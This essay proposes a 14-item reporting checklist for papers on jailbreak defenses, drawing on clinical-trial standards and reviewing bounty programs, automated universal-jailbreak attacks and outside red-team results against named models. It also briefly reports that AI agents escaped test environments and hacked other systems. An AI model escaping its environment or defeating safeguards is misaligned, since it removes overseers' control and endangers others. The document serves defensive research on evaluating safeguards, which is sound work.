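Doctors have to weigh a treatment's benefits against its harms, but trial reports often include little about harms. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 184 drug trials, 28% of which gave no details of how researchers had collected data on harms. CONSORT distinguishes between harms that researchers check for systematically and those they hear about only if someone mentions them. For a jailbreak defense, the main harms are over-refusal and lost capability. Researchers can check for over-refusal systematically by running a fixed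 set of harmless requests rather than waiting for users to complain. The results might be reported like this: "At the threshold that gave the 2%, the filter refused 31 of 2,000 harmless requests, and the model's score on a general ability test fell from 71% to 69%."

In a clinical trial, blinding means keeping people from knowing which patients got which treatment. It matters most when the outcome is partly a matter of opinion, as with pain and often with the harmfulness of a reply. When a defense is tested, the judge should not know whether the filter was on. The filter's stock refusal would reveal this, so the team can automatically count those replies as failed attacks, then shuffle the rest with replies from the undefended model. If the judge is a language model, its instructions should not mention the defense. The team should also set the cutoff for counting a reply as harmful before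 it knows which replies came from which system.

The paper should describe what the team did instead of relying on a label. When researchers surveyed the teams behind 200 trials described as "double blind", they found that the teams had blinded 18 different combinations of people. "Adaptive" is a similarly vague label for an attack.

Trial authors must also report important changes they made after the trial began. Hopewell and colleagues cite a comparison of 102 trials with their original plans, in which 62% of the reports had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. In another set of 48 trials, 40% had primary outcomes that differed from the plan. None of the 150 reports mentioned the changes. The timing of a change also matters, because a change made after seeing the results is more likely to bias them. A defense paper might include this disclosure: "After seeing the first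 results on the test requests, we lowered the filter's threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 and repeated every attack." Readers would then know that the team had tuned its filter on the test requests.

The conflict-of-interest item for trials can be used for defense papers almost word for word. In a study of 190 trials, the odds of a positive result were about three times as high when an author had a financial tie, and adjusting for who funded the trial made little difference. Hopewell and colleagues stress that a conflict is a risk of influence, not evidence of wrongdoing. In a defense paper, the statement should cover the people who ran the attacks as well as the authors, for example: "Two authors designed the filter and own shares in the company that sells it. They also ran the attacks and decided when to stop."

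CONSORT has an item on the people who deliver a treatment. It is used mainly for surgery and similar procedures, where results depend on skill. In a defense test, the nearest equivalent to those people is the attacker. A paper could include a sentence such as "Three people who had each tested language models for at least two years read the filter's code and attacked it for 40 hours."

Under CONSORT, researchers also have to define each outcome exactly, including when they measured it. For an attack success rate (ASR), the definition should give the number of tries instead of the time, as in "A request counts as broken if at least one of 100 tries draws a reply that both judges rate harmful." CONSORT also recommends reporting both the absolute and relative size of an effect, because a relative drop of 97% could mean a fall from 60% to 2% or from 3% to 0.1%.

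Finally, a clinical trial report has to describe the treatment, and any other care the patients received, in enough detail for others to repeat it. A defense paper likewise has to identify the exact filter and model, and any other safeguards that were running. Evertz and colleagues recommend reporting the model's version, how and when the researchers accessed it, and its quantization, which means storing the parameters with less precision to save memory. In their tests of attacks meant to extract a secret key, the attack success rate against one distributor's copies of CodeLlama was 19% without quantization and 58% at 4 bits. Against another distributor's copies, it was 18% and 15%. A paper that names only "CodeLlama 7B" doesn't identify which of these copies it tested.

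### Items that do not carry over

Three of CONSORT's items concern randomization. Researchers assign patients to treatments at random because patients differ in ways nobody can fully measure, and in most trials each patient gets only one treatment. A team testing a filter can send each request to the same model both with the filter on and with it off. Splitting 100 requests at random into two groups of 50 would produce half as many results for no benefit.

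Chance still affects the results when a team draws its requests from a larger pool or samples a model's replies, so the paper should describe how the team did so. The order of testing also matters when people carry out the attacks, because someone who gets the model to answer a request with the filter off may reuse the same method with the filter on. Medical researchers face a similar problem in crossover trials, in which each patient gets both treatments in turn.

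A company testing a filter on its live service, where different users send different requests, would have to randomly assign accounts to have the filter on or off. CONSORT's items would then apply nearly unchanged.

Some parts of CONSORT don't carry over to defense papers. Attackers can't be blinded the way patients are, because an adaptive test requires them to know about the defense. A table comparing the two groups at the start isn't needed, because the requests are the same with and without the defense. CONSORT's new item on involving patients in the design of a trial has only a loose equivalent. Nurses or security researchers, whose harmless questions can sound dangerous, could help choose the requests for measuring over-refusal.

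### What existing checklists ask about attacks

Several checklists and guidelines cover part of what a defense paper needs. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist with their papers. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote REFORMS, a set of 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues (2025), is a standard for how AI companies report tests of dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemistry and biology.

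The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deals most directly with safeguards against misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably including which attackers they must stop and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some block harmful answers, some keep certain people from using the system, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
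3. Gather evidence from human attackers, static tests and automated attacks, and have outsiders either collect some of it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write a justification that outsiders can criticize.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a short template of questions for developers. The first step would have the filter team replace "the filter works" with a testable requirement. The fourth step has no counterpart in CONSORT, but defense papers need it because a new attack can make a 2% result out of date within weeks.

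| Instrument | Written for | What it covers that bears on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Any machine-learning paper | Experimental details, error bars, limitations, computing used |
| REFORMS | Science that uses machine learning | Data, leakage between training and test, uncertainty, limits of the claim |
| STREAM | Companies' reports on dangerous capabilities | How hard testers tried to draw out what the model can do |
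| CONSORT-AI | Trials of medical AI | Version, errors, access to code; nothing on attackers |
| AISI's principles | Companies that release advanced models | Which attackers, kinds of evidence, outside testers, reassessment |
| Beyer and colleagues | Papers on attacks and defenses | Budgets, number of tries, choice of requests, judges, over-refusal |
| Evertz and colleagues | Security papers that use language models | Exact model and settings, checks on automated judges, scope of claims |

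Beyer and colleagues give the most useful advice on measuring an ASR. They recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or the same success rate, separating attacks that get one try from those that get many, and reporting results from more than one judge. For any new defense, they also recommend having people check a small sample of the judge's verdicts, perhaps 100.

None of these instruments requires authors to list every attack they tried, including those they abandoned. The NeurIPS guidelines come closest. They ask whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example because some experiments failed, but authors can answer without saying what failed or why. Tramèr et al. and Nasr et al. give useful advice on testing defenses, but reviewers can check a completed form more easily than they can check whether a paper followed advice.

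The instruments also don't require a team to report how often it redesigned its attack after a failure, or who decided to stop and what that person stood to gain. AISI's advice to bring in outsiders partly addresses the second problem. But outsiders can also stop early, so readers would still need to know how long they worked and what they were paid for.

### The checklist

The 14 items below combine the parts of CONSORT that apply to defense papers with the instruments described above, and add items that those sources lack. Authors may answer "not done" to any item but may not leave one blank.

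| Item | What the paper must state |
|---|---|
| 1. Claim | What the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend, and the highest ASR claimed within those limits. The abstract gives the same limits |
| 2. Defense | Versions and settings of the defense and the model, other safeguards that were running, and the dates of the test |
| 3. Comparison | The ASR without the defense, using the same requests, attacks, number of tries and judge |
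| 4. Requests | Their source, how the team chose them, any overlap with training data, and how many it selected, excluded, attacked, lost to errors and counted |
| 5. Attacks tried | Every attack, from development to the final test, with its class, access, budget and result, including abandoned ones; also the date of the newest published attack considered |
| 6. Adaptation | What the attackers thought the defense relied on, how they changed each attack to exploit it, and how many times they redesigned it |
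| 7. Attackers | Who they were, their experience, what they knew about the defense, how long they worked and what they gained from success |
| 8. Budget and stopping | The ASR at several budgets, whether it was still rising at the end, and who decided to stop and why |
| 9. Judge | What counts as success, who or what decided, the error rates on replies from the defended model, and whether the judge knew if the defense was on |
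| 10. Result | For each attack and for all attacks combined, requests broken out of requests attacked, with a confidence interval |
| 11. Harms | Over-refusal and lost capability at the same settings as the main result, and any added delay or cost |
| 12. Plan and changes | Where to find the registered plan, if there is one, and every change to the defense, attacks, judge or main measure after the first results |
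| 13. Interests | Who paid for the work, and who among the authors and attackers designed, sells or competes with the defense |
| 14. Access | Where others can get the defense, the attack code and the judged replies, and what the team withheld and why |

Item 5 doesn't require the text of any attack. Readers can judge how hard the test was from each attack's class, access, budget and result, and a team can restrict dangerous details to people it trusts. Item 10 covers all attacks combined because a real attacker can switch methods when one fails.

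### The checklist completed for the 2% claim

Suppose someone fills in the checklist for the invented filter, using only what the team's paper says.

| Item | What the paper says | What this means for the 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | The filter "stops jailbreaks" | No test of this size could support the claim |
| 2. Defense | Filter version and threshold; the model's name but not its version | Others may get a different figure |
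| 3. Comparison | 60% without the filter; number of tries blank | Some of the drop may come from allowing fewer tries |
| 4. Requests | 100 from a public set; selection and exclusions blank | Awkward requests or failed runs may be missing |
| 5. Attacks tried | Five published attacks; any others blank | One unreported success could raise the figure to any level |
| 6. Adaptation | None | The figure covers only attackers who ignore the filter |
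| 7. Attackers | The filter's designers | They had a reason to stop early |
| 8. Budget and stopping | Each attack once per request | With 50 times as many tries, the figure could be anywhere from 2% to about 64%, or more if tries build on one another |
| 9. Judge | A program that looks for stock refusals; no human check | The 60% may be too high, and the 2% could be wrong in either direction |
| 10. Result | Two of 100, all five attacks combined; interval blank | Readers can work out the interval for themselves |
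| 11. Harms | Mathematics score unchanged; over-refusal blank | The filter may refuse anything that sounds dangerous |
| 12. Plan and changes | Blank | The team may have tuned the filter on these 100 requests |
| 13. Interests | No outside funding | Item 7 already shows the main conflict |
| 14. Access | Code on request | Retesting is harder, but the figure itself is unaffected |

The most important blanks are items 5 and 12, because only the team can fill them in and either answer could make the 2% worthless. The next most important are the number of tries (item 3), which the team probably knows, and over-refusal (item 11), which it could measure in an afternoon. The missing confidence interval and model version matter less. A reader can calculate the interval, and the version matters mainly to someone who wants to repeat the test.

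The answer to item 6 is honest, but it weakens the paper's case more than most of the blank items do, because it rules out any claim about attackers who know the filter is there.

If the team confirmed that it had tried no other attacks and hadn't tuned the filter on the test requests, the paper could support a narrower claim: "When we ran five published attacks once each, without adapting them, our filter let through answers to two of 100 requests that an automated judge counted as harmful answers."

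### Whether checklists change what authors report

Medical journals have the longest record with reporting checklists. Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review that pooled 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Trial reports in journals that endorsed the CONSORT checklist covered 25 of 27 items more completely than reports in journals that didn't. Hopewell and colleagues say this can't prove that CONSORT caused the difference. Journals that endorse it may have stricter editors or attract more careful authors.

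Even so, progress has been slow. In a review of 622 trials in leading anesthesiology journals, 38% of the reports didn't say explicitly whether the trial was blinded. The share that stated whether patients, care providers and data collectors were blinded rose from 10% to 26% over the years reviewed, but most reports still left this out, although it would have taken only one sentence to include.

Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) looked at CONSORT-AI in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*. They checked 65 trials published after the extension came out and found that the median trial met 90% of all the CONSORT and CONSORT-AI items. (They counted an item as met if it didn't apply.)

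| Group of trials | Number | Median share of items met |
|---|---|---|
| Authors reported using CONSORT-AI | 10 | 96% |
| Authors reported using CONSORT 2010 only | 9 | 92% |
| Authors mentioned no guideline | 41 | 84% |
| Journal required CONSORT 2010 | 30 | 92% |
| Journal required no guideline | 35 | 82% |

The comparison has the same weakness as the Cochrane review, since careful authors are more likely to use a checklist. Despite the high median, only 20% of the trials met the item on which version of the algorithm the researchers used, and only 42% met the item on access to the system or its code. Those are two of the items that someone retesting a jailbreak defense would need most. An overall score would be a poor way to judge a defense paper, because a paper could score 90% on a checklist and still leave out the attack that worked.

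Some of the clearest evidence that a requirement can change reporting comes from an item on patient involvement. The medical journal *The BMJ* began requiring authors to state how patients had helped to design or run a study, and its sister journals later did the same. According to Hopewell and colleagues, about 80% of trial reports in those journals then included such a statement, compared with an estimated 0% to 5% in journals without the rule. But only about 40% of the statements reported any involvement. A rule that defense papers must describe their adaptive attacks might well have a similar result at first, with most papers including a statement but many reporting no such attacks. Readers would at least learn how many papers had none.

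There is less evidence from machine learning. In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy encouraging authors to release their code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2021) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019. Because the checklist and the policy were introduced together, nobody knows how much each contributed, though the policy seems the more likely cause.

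For language processing, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analyzed 10,405 checklist responses in *Reproducibility in NLP*. They found signs that authors reported more about their settings, summary statistics and computing use after conferences introduced the checklist. Submissions with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted, which gives authors a reason to report more, but also to tick "yes" for items they only partly meet. Authors said they would release their code for only 46% of submissions, so many were willing to answer "no" to at least that question.

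None of these studies measured whether the research itself improved. They also didn't cover adaptive attacks, so the case for a defense checklist rests on an analogy with items that are easier and less embarrassing to report.

### Box-ticking and small research groups

Authors can answer a yes-or-no question such as "Did you test against adaptive attacks?" without thinking about it. Both teams that attacked JBShield could have answered "yes", though one measured 0% and the other 47%. The checklist above therefore calls for names, counts and reasons. "We redesigned the attack zero times" is as quick to write as "yes" and gives the reader much more information. Hopewell and colleagues also recommend that authors submit the completed checklist with the paper and show where each item appears, which makes an empty answer easier to spot.

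People can still lie when asked for specific answers, but, as with registration, a false statement is riskier than silence. If someone falsely writes "we tried these five attacks and no others", a colleague could reveal the lie, or someone could find the other attacks in the logs.

A complete form may also reassure readers more than it should, as Carlini and colleagues warned about their own checklist. Evertz and colleagues say their guidelines are "not meant to serve as a fixed checklist". Attackers will find methods that no current checklist mentions. A reviewer should therefore read the answers to items 5 to 8 and ask whether a determined attacker would have tried more, instead of just counting completed boxes.

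The burden on small groups is a more serious objection. Beyer and colleagues point out that requiring larger tests could shut out university researchers with little computing power and slow the testing of new ideas. If a checklist in practice required a month of expert attacks, only a few large companies could meet it, and they have their own reasons to want good results.

Most of the 14 items cover things the team already knows. Listing the attacks, changes, exclusions and conflicts takes no computing, and measuring over-refusal takes little. Checking 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand takes a little over three hours at two minutes each. Adapting the attacks and running them at several budgets takes the most resources, and a team that lacks them may write "not done" and limit its claim accordingly. Poor reporting also creates work for other researchers. Beyer and colleagues note that when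 a paper uses its own undocumented selection of requests, later researchers often have to rerun older methods before they can compare anything with them.

The checklist works only if reviewers accept "not done" as an answer. If they reject every paper that discloses it tested no adaptive attack, but accept papers that are vague about it, honest small groups will do worse than before. Reviewers would have to compare each paper's claims with its tests, accepting a paper that limits its claims to the five old attacks it tested and sending back one that tested the same five but claimed to stop jailbreaks in general.

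## Who checks the claims and enforces the standards

Registries and checklists work only if someone notices when an entry is missing, empty or false. Medical journals have required registration for about twenty years, and their experience shows which checks people actually do.

### What enforcement achieved in medicine

Researchers had been able to register clinical trials for years, but the leading medical journals didn't require it. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals, which include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, would consider a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule took effect in July 2005. The largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, held 13,153 trials before the policy and 22,714 a month after it took effect.

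Some early entries in clinical trial registries were nearly useless. De Angelis, Drazen and fellow journal editors (2005) complained in *Update on Trials Registration* that certain drug companies had written "investigational drug" where the drug's name belonged. The editors adopted a list of 20 required items, including the primary outcome and the planned number of patients, and warned that they would treat an entry with blank or uninformative fields as inadequate.

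A US law followed in 2007. According to *Clinical trial registration and reporting*, researchers must register trials covered by the law within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and report results within 12 months of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs from before and after the law applied. Researchers had registered 64% of the 101 earlier trials and posted results for 10%. They had registered and posted results for all 41 later trials. The journals' rule probably explains some of the increase in registration.

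Registration did not stop researchers from switching outcomes. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials published during six weeks in 2015 by five leading journals that CONSORT listed as endorsing its guidelines. They found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the trials (87%). The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without declaring them. Many of these discrepancies may not have affected the conclusions, but 13 trials left out at least one planned primary outcome.

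Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare an article with its plan, which had taken the researchers between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at *JAMA* said they carefully checked for discrepancies, but 11 of their 13 trials had needed a letter.

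An editor can see in a minute whether a trial has a registration number, and the threat of rejection made researchers get one. Comparing the planned outcomes with the reported ones takes hours, and nobody was doing it reliably. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe a similar problem in economics, where a journal required authors to deposit their data but a later check found deposits for only 68 of the 266 articles that needed one.

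A machine-learning conference could easily refuse defense papers that lack a completed checklist, but someone would have to compare each paper with its plan and logs to find out whether the answers are true. If this took as long as it did for the medical trials, 50 papers would need between 50 and 350 hours, which a large conference could manage. The comparison would catch only selective reporting, and someone would still have to attack the defense to find out whether the paper's own attacks were weak.

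### Who could check a defense claim

| Checker | What they can see | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviewers | The paper and sometimes the code | Time to attack the defense, and any record of unreported tests |
| Artifact evaluators | The code and instructions for running it | The job of trying different attacks |
| Researchers who write refutations | The published paper and any released code | Access to closed systems, and a reward if their attack fails |
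| Contestants | The system's replies | Details of the design, and a say in the rules |
| Government institutes | Closed systems, sometimes before release | Power to demand access |
| Regulators | Internal documents that a company must hand over | Experience in attacking models, and authority over most research papers |

Peer reviewers have very little time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that the NeurIPS conference received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, up tenfold in less than a decade. Its unpaid reviewers have a few weeks to read them. A reviewer can ask why the filter team ran only five old attacks, but doesn't have a month to build a better attack.

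Some security conferences, including USENIX Security, also use artifact evaluation, in which volunteers run the authors' code and award a badge if it reproduces the main results. This would catch a bug or a made-up number, but the invented filter would still earn a badge despite its weak test. The evaluators could learn more if they asked for the complete logs and looked for attacks that the paper doesn't mention.

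Schaeffer and colleagues propose that the main machine-learning conferences create a track for refutations and critiques of published papers. Most conferences have no editorial board that can withdraw a flawed paper or attach a correction, so critics often turn to blogs and social media. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a researcher who found that a new training method had beaten only a badly tuned rival, but who never wrote this up formally because he thought the field wouldn't value it. In the proposed track, researchers whose paper is criticized could take part in the review, which should make the critique fairer.

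Good conferences already accept retests of famous defenses, so the track would help most with retests of less prominent ones. It would not fix the shortage of published reports of failed attempts to break a defense, because those results refute nothing. A conference that wants to know which defenses withstand attack would have to accept those reports too.

Public contests supply many motivated attackers. In the 2025 human red-teaming contest, participants beat every challenge. However, the organizer decides what counts as a win, how long the contest lasts and how much it pays. A small prize may attract few skilled attackers.

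Government institutes can test systems that other outsiders can't reach. Britain's AISI works with companies by agreement, sometimes before a model's release. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes automated checks that take a few days and expert attacks that take several weeks. AISI's staff thought the science was too young for such tests to certify a system as safe.

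Later results support that caution. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that AISI's testers had broken every system they tried, though the time they needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. A pass-or-fail certificate would not have shown that improvement.

### Claims that nobody has to accept for publication

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on its own tests. The company doesn't need a journal or conference to accept this report, so neither can enforce a standard by rejecting it. Davies observes that outsiders have trouble following the state of jailbreaking because the evidence is scattered across system cards, academic reports and social media posts that often support different conclusions.

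In the system card for Claude Fable 5, for example, Anthropic describes the model's cybersecurity classifiers as effective at detecting hacking requests, which the system then passes to an older model. The card covers both internal and outside tests, but readers get the outside testers' results through Anthropic, which hired or invited those testers.

Shortly after Fable 5's release in June 2026, an outsider claimed to have jailbroken it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Such disputes are hard to settle without an agreed definition. Anthropic is now developing a framework with partner organizations for rating the severity of jailbreaks, and has published an early draft. A shared scale would help resolve these disputes, especially if someone other than the developer applied it.

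### Anthropic's claims about Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company has published detailed claims about them, and outsiders have attacked them repeatedly. In the version that *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced, one classifier checks the request and another checks the answer as the model writes it. The developers train both on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

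The researchers tested for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. They argue that these are the main danger because a novice building a weapon would need reliable help with many steps. In a bounty program, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, though some participants extracted harmful information.

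That result applies to a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The team then built a more usable version and tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts. The attack success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues explain that the two systems were different, but a hurried reader could easily credit one system with both the 3,000 hours of testing and the low refusal rate.

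In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

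The demonstration was a good test in several ways. The attackers had money to gain, the classifiers stayed fixed, and Anthropic announced the unfavorable result within days. An automatic grader also showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which is help a real attacker would lack. The main weakness is that Anthropic wrote the definition of "universal" and decided which jailbreaks met it.

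Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe later versions of the defense. They attacked the older design again and found two kinds of attack that evaded it, then compared four systems through bounty programs with eight questions. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to at least six of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

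| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a costlier one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production system, which also monitors the model's internal states | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

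The production system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities per attempt, about a quarter of the older design's, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the two systems were equally easy to break and each attempt were independent, there would still be about a 15% chance that the production system had at most one of their 14 vulnerabilities. The programs also differed in the models they protected and in some of their questions and rewards.

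Cunningham and colleagues contrast the production system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. In their own comparison of the four systems, the older design's rate is 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is much smaller. The saving in computing is large, as the production system uses 3.5% as much as the older design.

The table shows zero for the third system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. The main text mentions only that no jailbreak from the program answered all the questions. Both statements are true, but readers need to see them together to judge the system.

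### What outside testers found in 2026

In February 2026 AISI announced a fully automated method for creating universal jailbreaks. The method only needs to see whether the system blocks each input, and AISI believes it is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Hours of human effort alone therefore no longer show how hard the classifiers are to break. A company can still make such an attack harder by watching for accounts that trigger many blocks.

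*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested two newer models with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Both models resisted most attacks. Most of the successful attacks adapted over several rounds, while attacks that only disguised the request almost never worked. Because the requests cover so many categories, the study tests the models' defenses as a whole, not the weapons classifiers alone.

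*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared models from several companies in July 2026. The researchers, from the safety organization FAR.AI, built 1,000 jailbreaks by randomly combining known techniques, and an experienced attacker chose another 500 combinations. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of 72 requests in one field, such as biology or hacking.

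| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert choices |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. It is good evidence that some companies' safeguards stop widely available attacks and others' do not. But Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to its target, such as AISI's automated method, so their zero for Fable 5 doesn't conflict with AISI's success against Constitutional Classifiers.

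Their judge also made it hard for a jailbreak to count as universal. People checked 600 verdicts and found that the judge had missed 23.6% of the successful attacks. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely above the threshold. In biology the judge missed 33%, so even a perfect jailbreak might fall short. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks but argue that the ranking would not change, which seems right given the size of the gap.

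Outside testers have sometimes worked with the company before. Cunningham and colleagues thank AISI and FAR.AI for attacking earlier versions of their classifiers. This work gives the testers valuable experience, but they may also want to keep their access, so their reports should disclose the relationship.

### From a test result to a decision about risk

None of these results shows whether a safeguard is good enough for a model to be released. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces an example safety case, which AISI wrote with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

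The developer has testers attack the safeguards to estimate how much effort a malicious user would need to get past them. It can test parts of the safeguards separately and combine the results. It puts the estimate into an "uplift model", together with evidence about what the AI system can do and who might misuse it. It uses the model to estimate how much the extra effort would discourage real attackers, and so how much risk remains. It then compares that risk with a limit it set beforehand.

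As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people a year would seek a model's help with a serious attack, and the help would raise each person's chance of success by one in 10,000. Without safeguards, the model would cause an expected 0.1 extra attacks a year. Testers find that getting past the safeguards takes 30 hours, and the developer assumes that 2% of the 1,000 people would persist that long. This lowers the expected number to 0.002, which is under the developer's limit of 0.005. If 10% would persist, the same test result would give an expected 0.01 attacks, and the model would fail.

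The weakest part of the argument may therefore be the assumption about real attackers, which testing the safeguards can't check. A safety case at least states the assumption, so critics can challenge it. In AISI's example, the developer keeps measuring risk after release because new jailbreaks keep appearing, for instance through a permanent bounty program. If the risk rises too far, the developer improves the safeguards or changes the release.

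### The law in late 2026

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those classed as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate their models, carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 offers one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model that describes the safeguards and their limitations and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. Under the code, safeguards should also withstand attacks such as jailbreaks.

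Officials can therefore see much more than the public. Signatories publish only summaries, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. They may leave out details that would weaken the safeguards if published. Neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum attack success rate.

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate AI models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, but those incidents don't show whether the companies'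 jailbreak defenses work as claimed.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has not announced a finding that either company deceived anyone.

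Under the FTC's long-standing advertising policy, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. By that standard, a vendor that advertised the invented filter as stopping jailbreaks might struggle to defend the claim with tests against five old attacks. This is an inference from the general policy, not a description of what the FTC is investigating now.

The FTC can subpoena evidence that other checkers rarely see, such as logs of attacks that a company ran and never reported. These records could reveal some of the unreported results, as the FDA's files did for antidepressant trials. But the FDA routinely receives trial results before it approves a drug, whereas the FTC usually asks for documents after a product is on sale and it has become suspicious.

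### What to publish and what to show a reviewer

Checking a claim requires details, some of which would help an attacker. Timm and colleagues published their counts, methods and error rates but redacted information about the jailbreaks that worked. They sent the full version to the AI companies before release and offer it to government bodies, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. The AI Security Institute likewise recommends that developers show outside reviewers their full justification and consider publishing a redacted version.

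The checklist lets authors withhold the text of their attacks, and the same approach works for other sensitive details:

| Subject | What readers need | What can go to a trusted reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Class, access, budget and result of each | Exact text and code |
| Harmful requests | Topics, number and how the team chose them | Wording |
| Replies | How many counted as harmful, by what standard, and the judge's error rates | The replies themselves |
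| Defense | Version, general design and refusal rate | Thresholds and training data |
| Tests left out of the paper | How many, their results and why the team left them out | Complete logs |

Withholding the details of an attack prevents honest researchers from building on it, and a student without a reputation may not qualify for access. Secrecy may also achieve little when the technique is already public, as most of those in the FAR.AI test were. A developer could reduce these problems by releasing more details once it has fixed the weakness, unless the same attack still works on other companies' models.

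A reviewer who receives the full version should compare the logs with the paper, rerun a sample of the attacks and publish a signed statement of what they found. It would be better for a conference or government institute to appoint the reviewer, because a company that chooses and pays the reviewer may pick a lenient one.

For the invented filter, the statement could be two sentences: "The logs contain eight attacks. The paper omits three, one of which succeeded on 41 of the 100 requests." This would give an attacker almost no useful information, but every reader would know to disregard the 2%.
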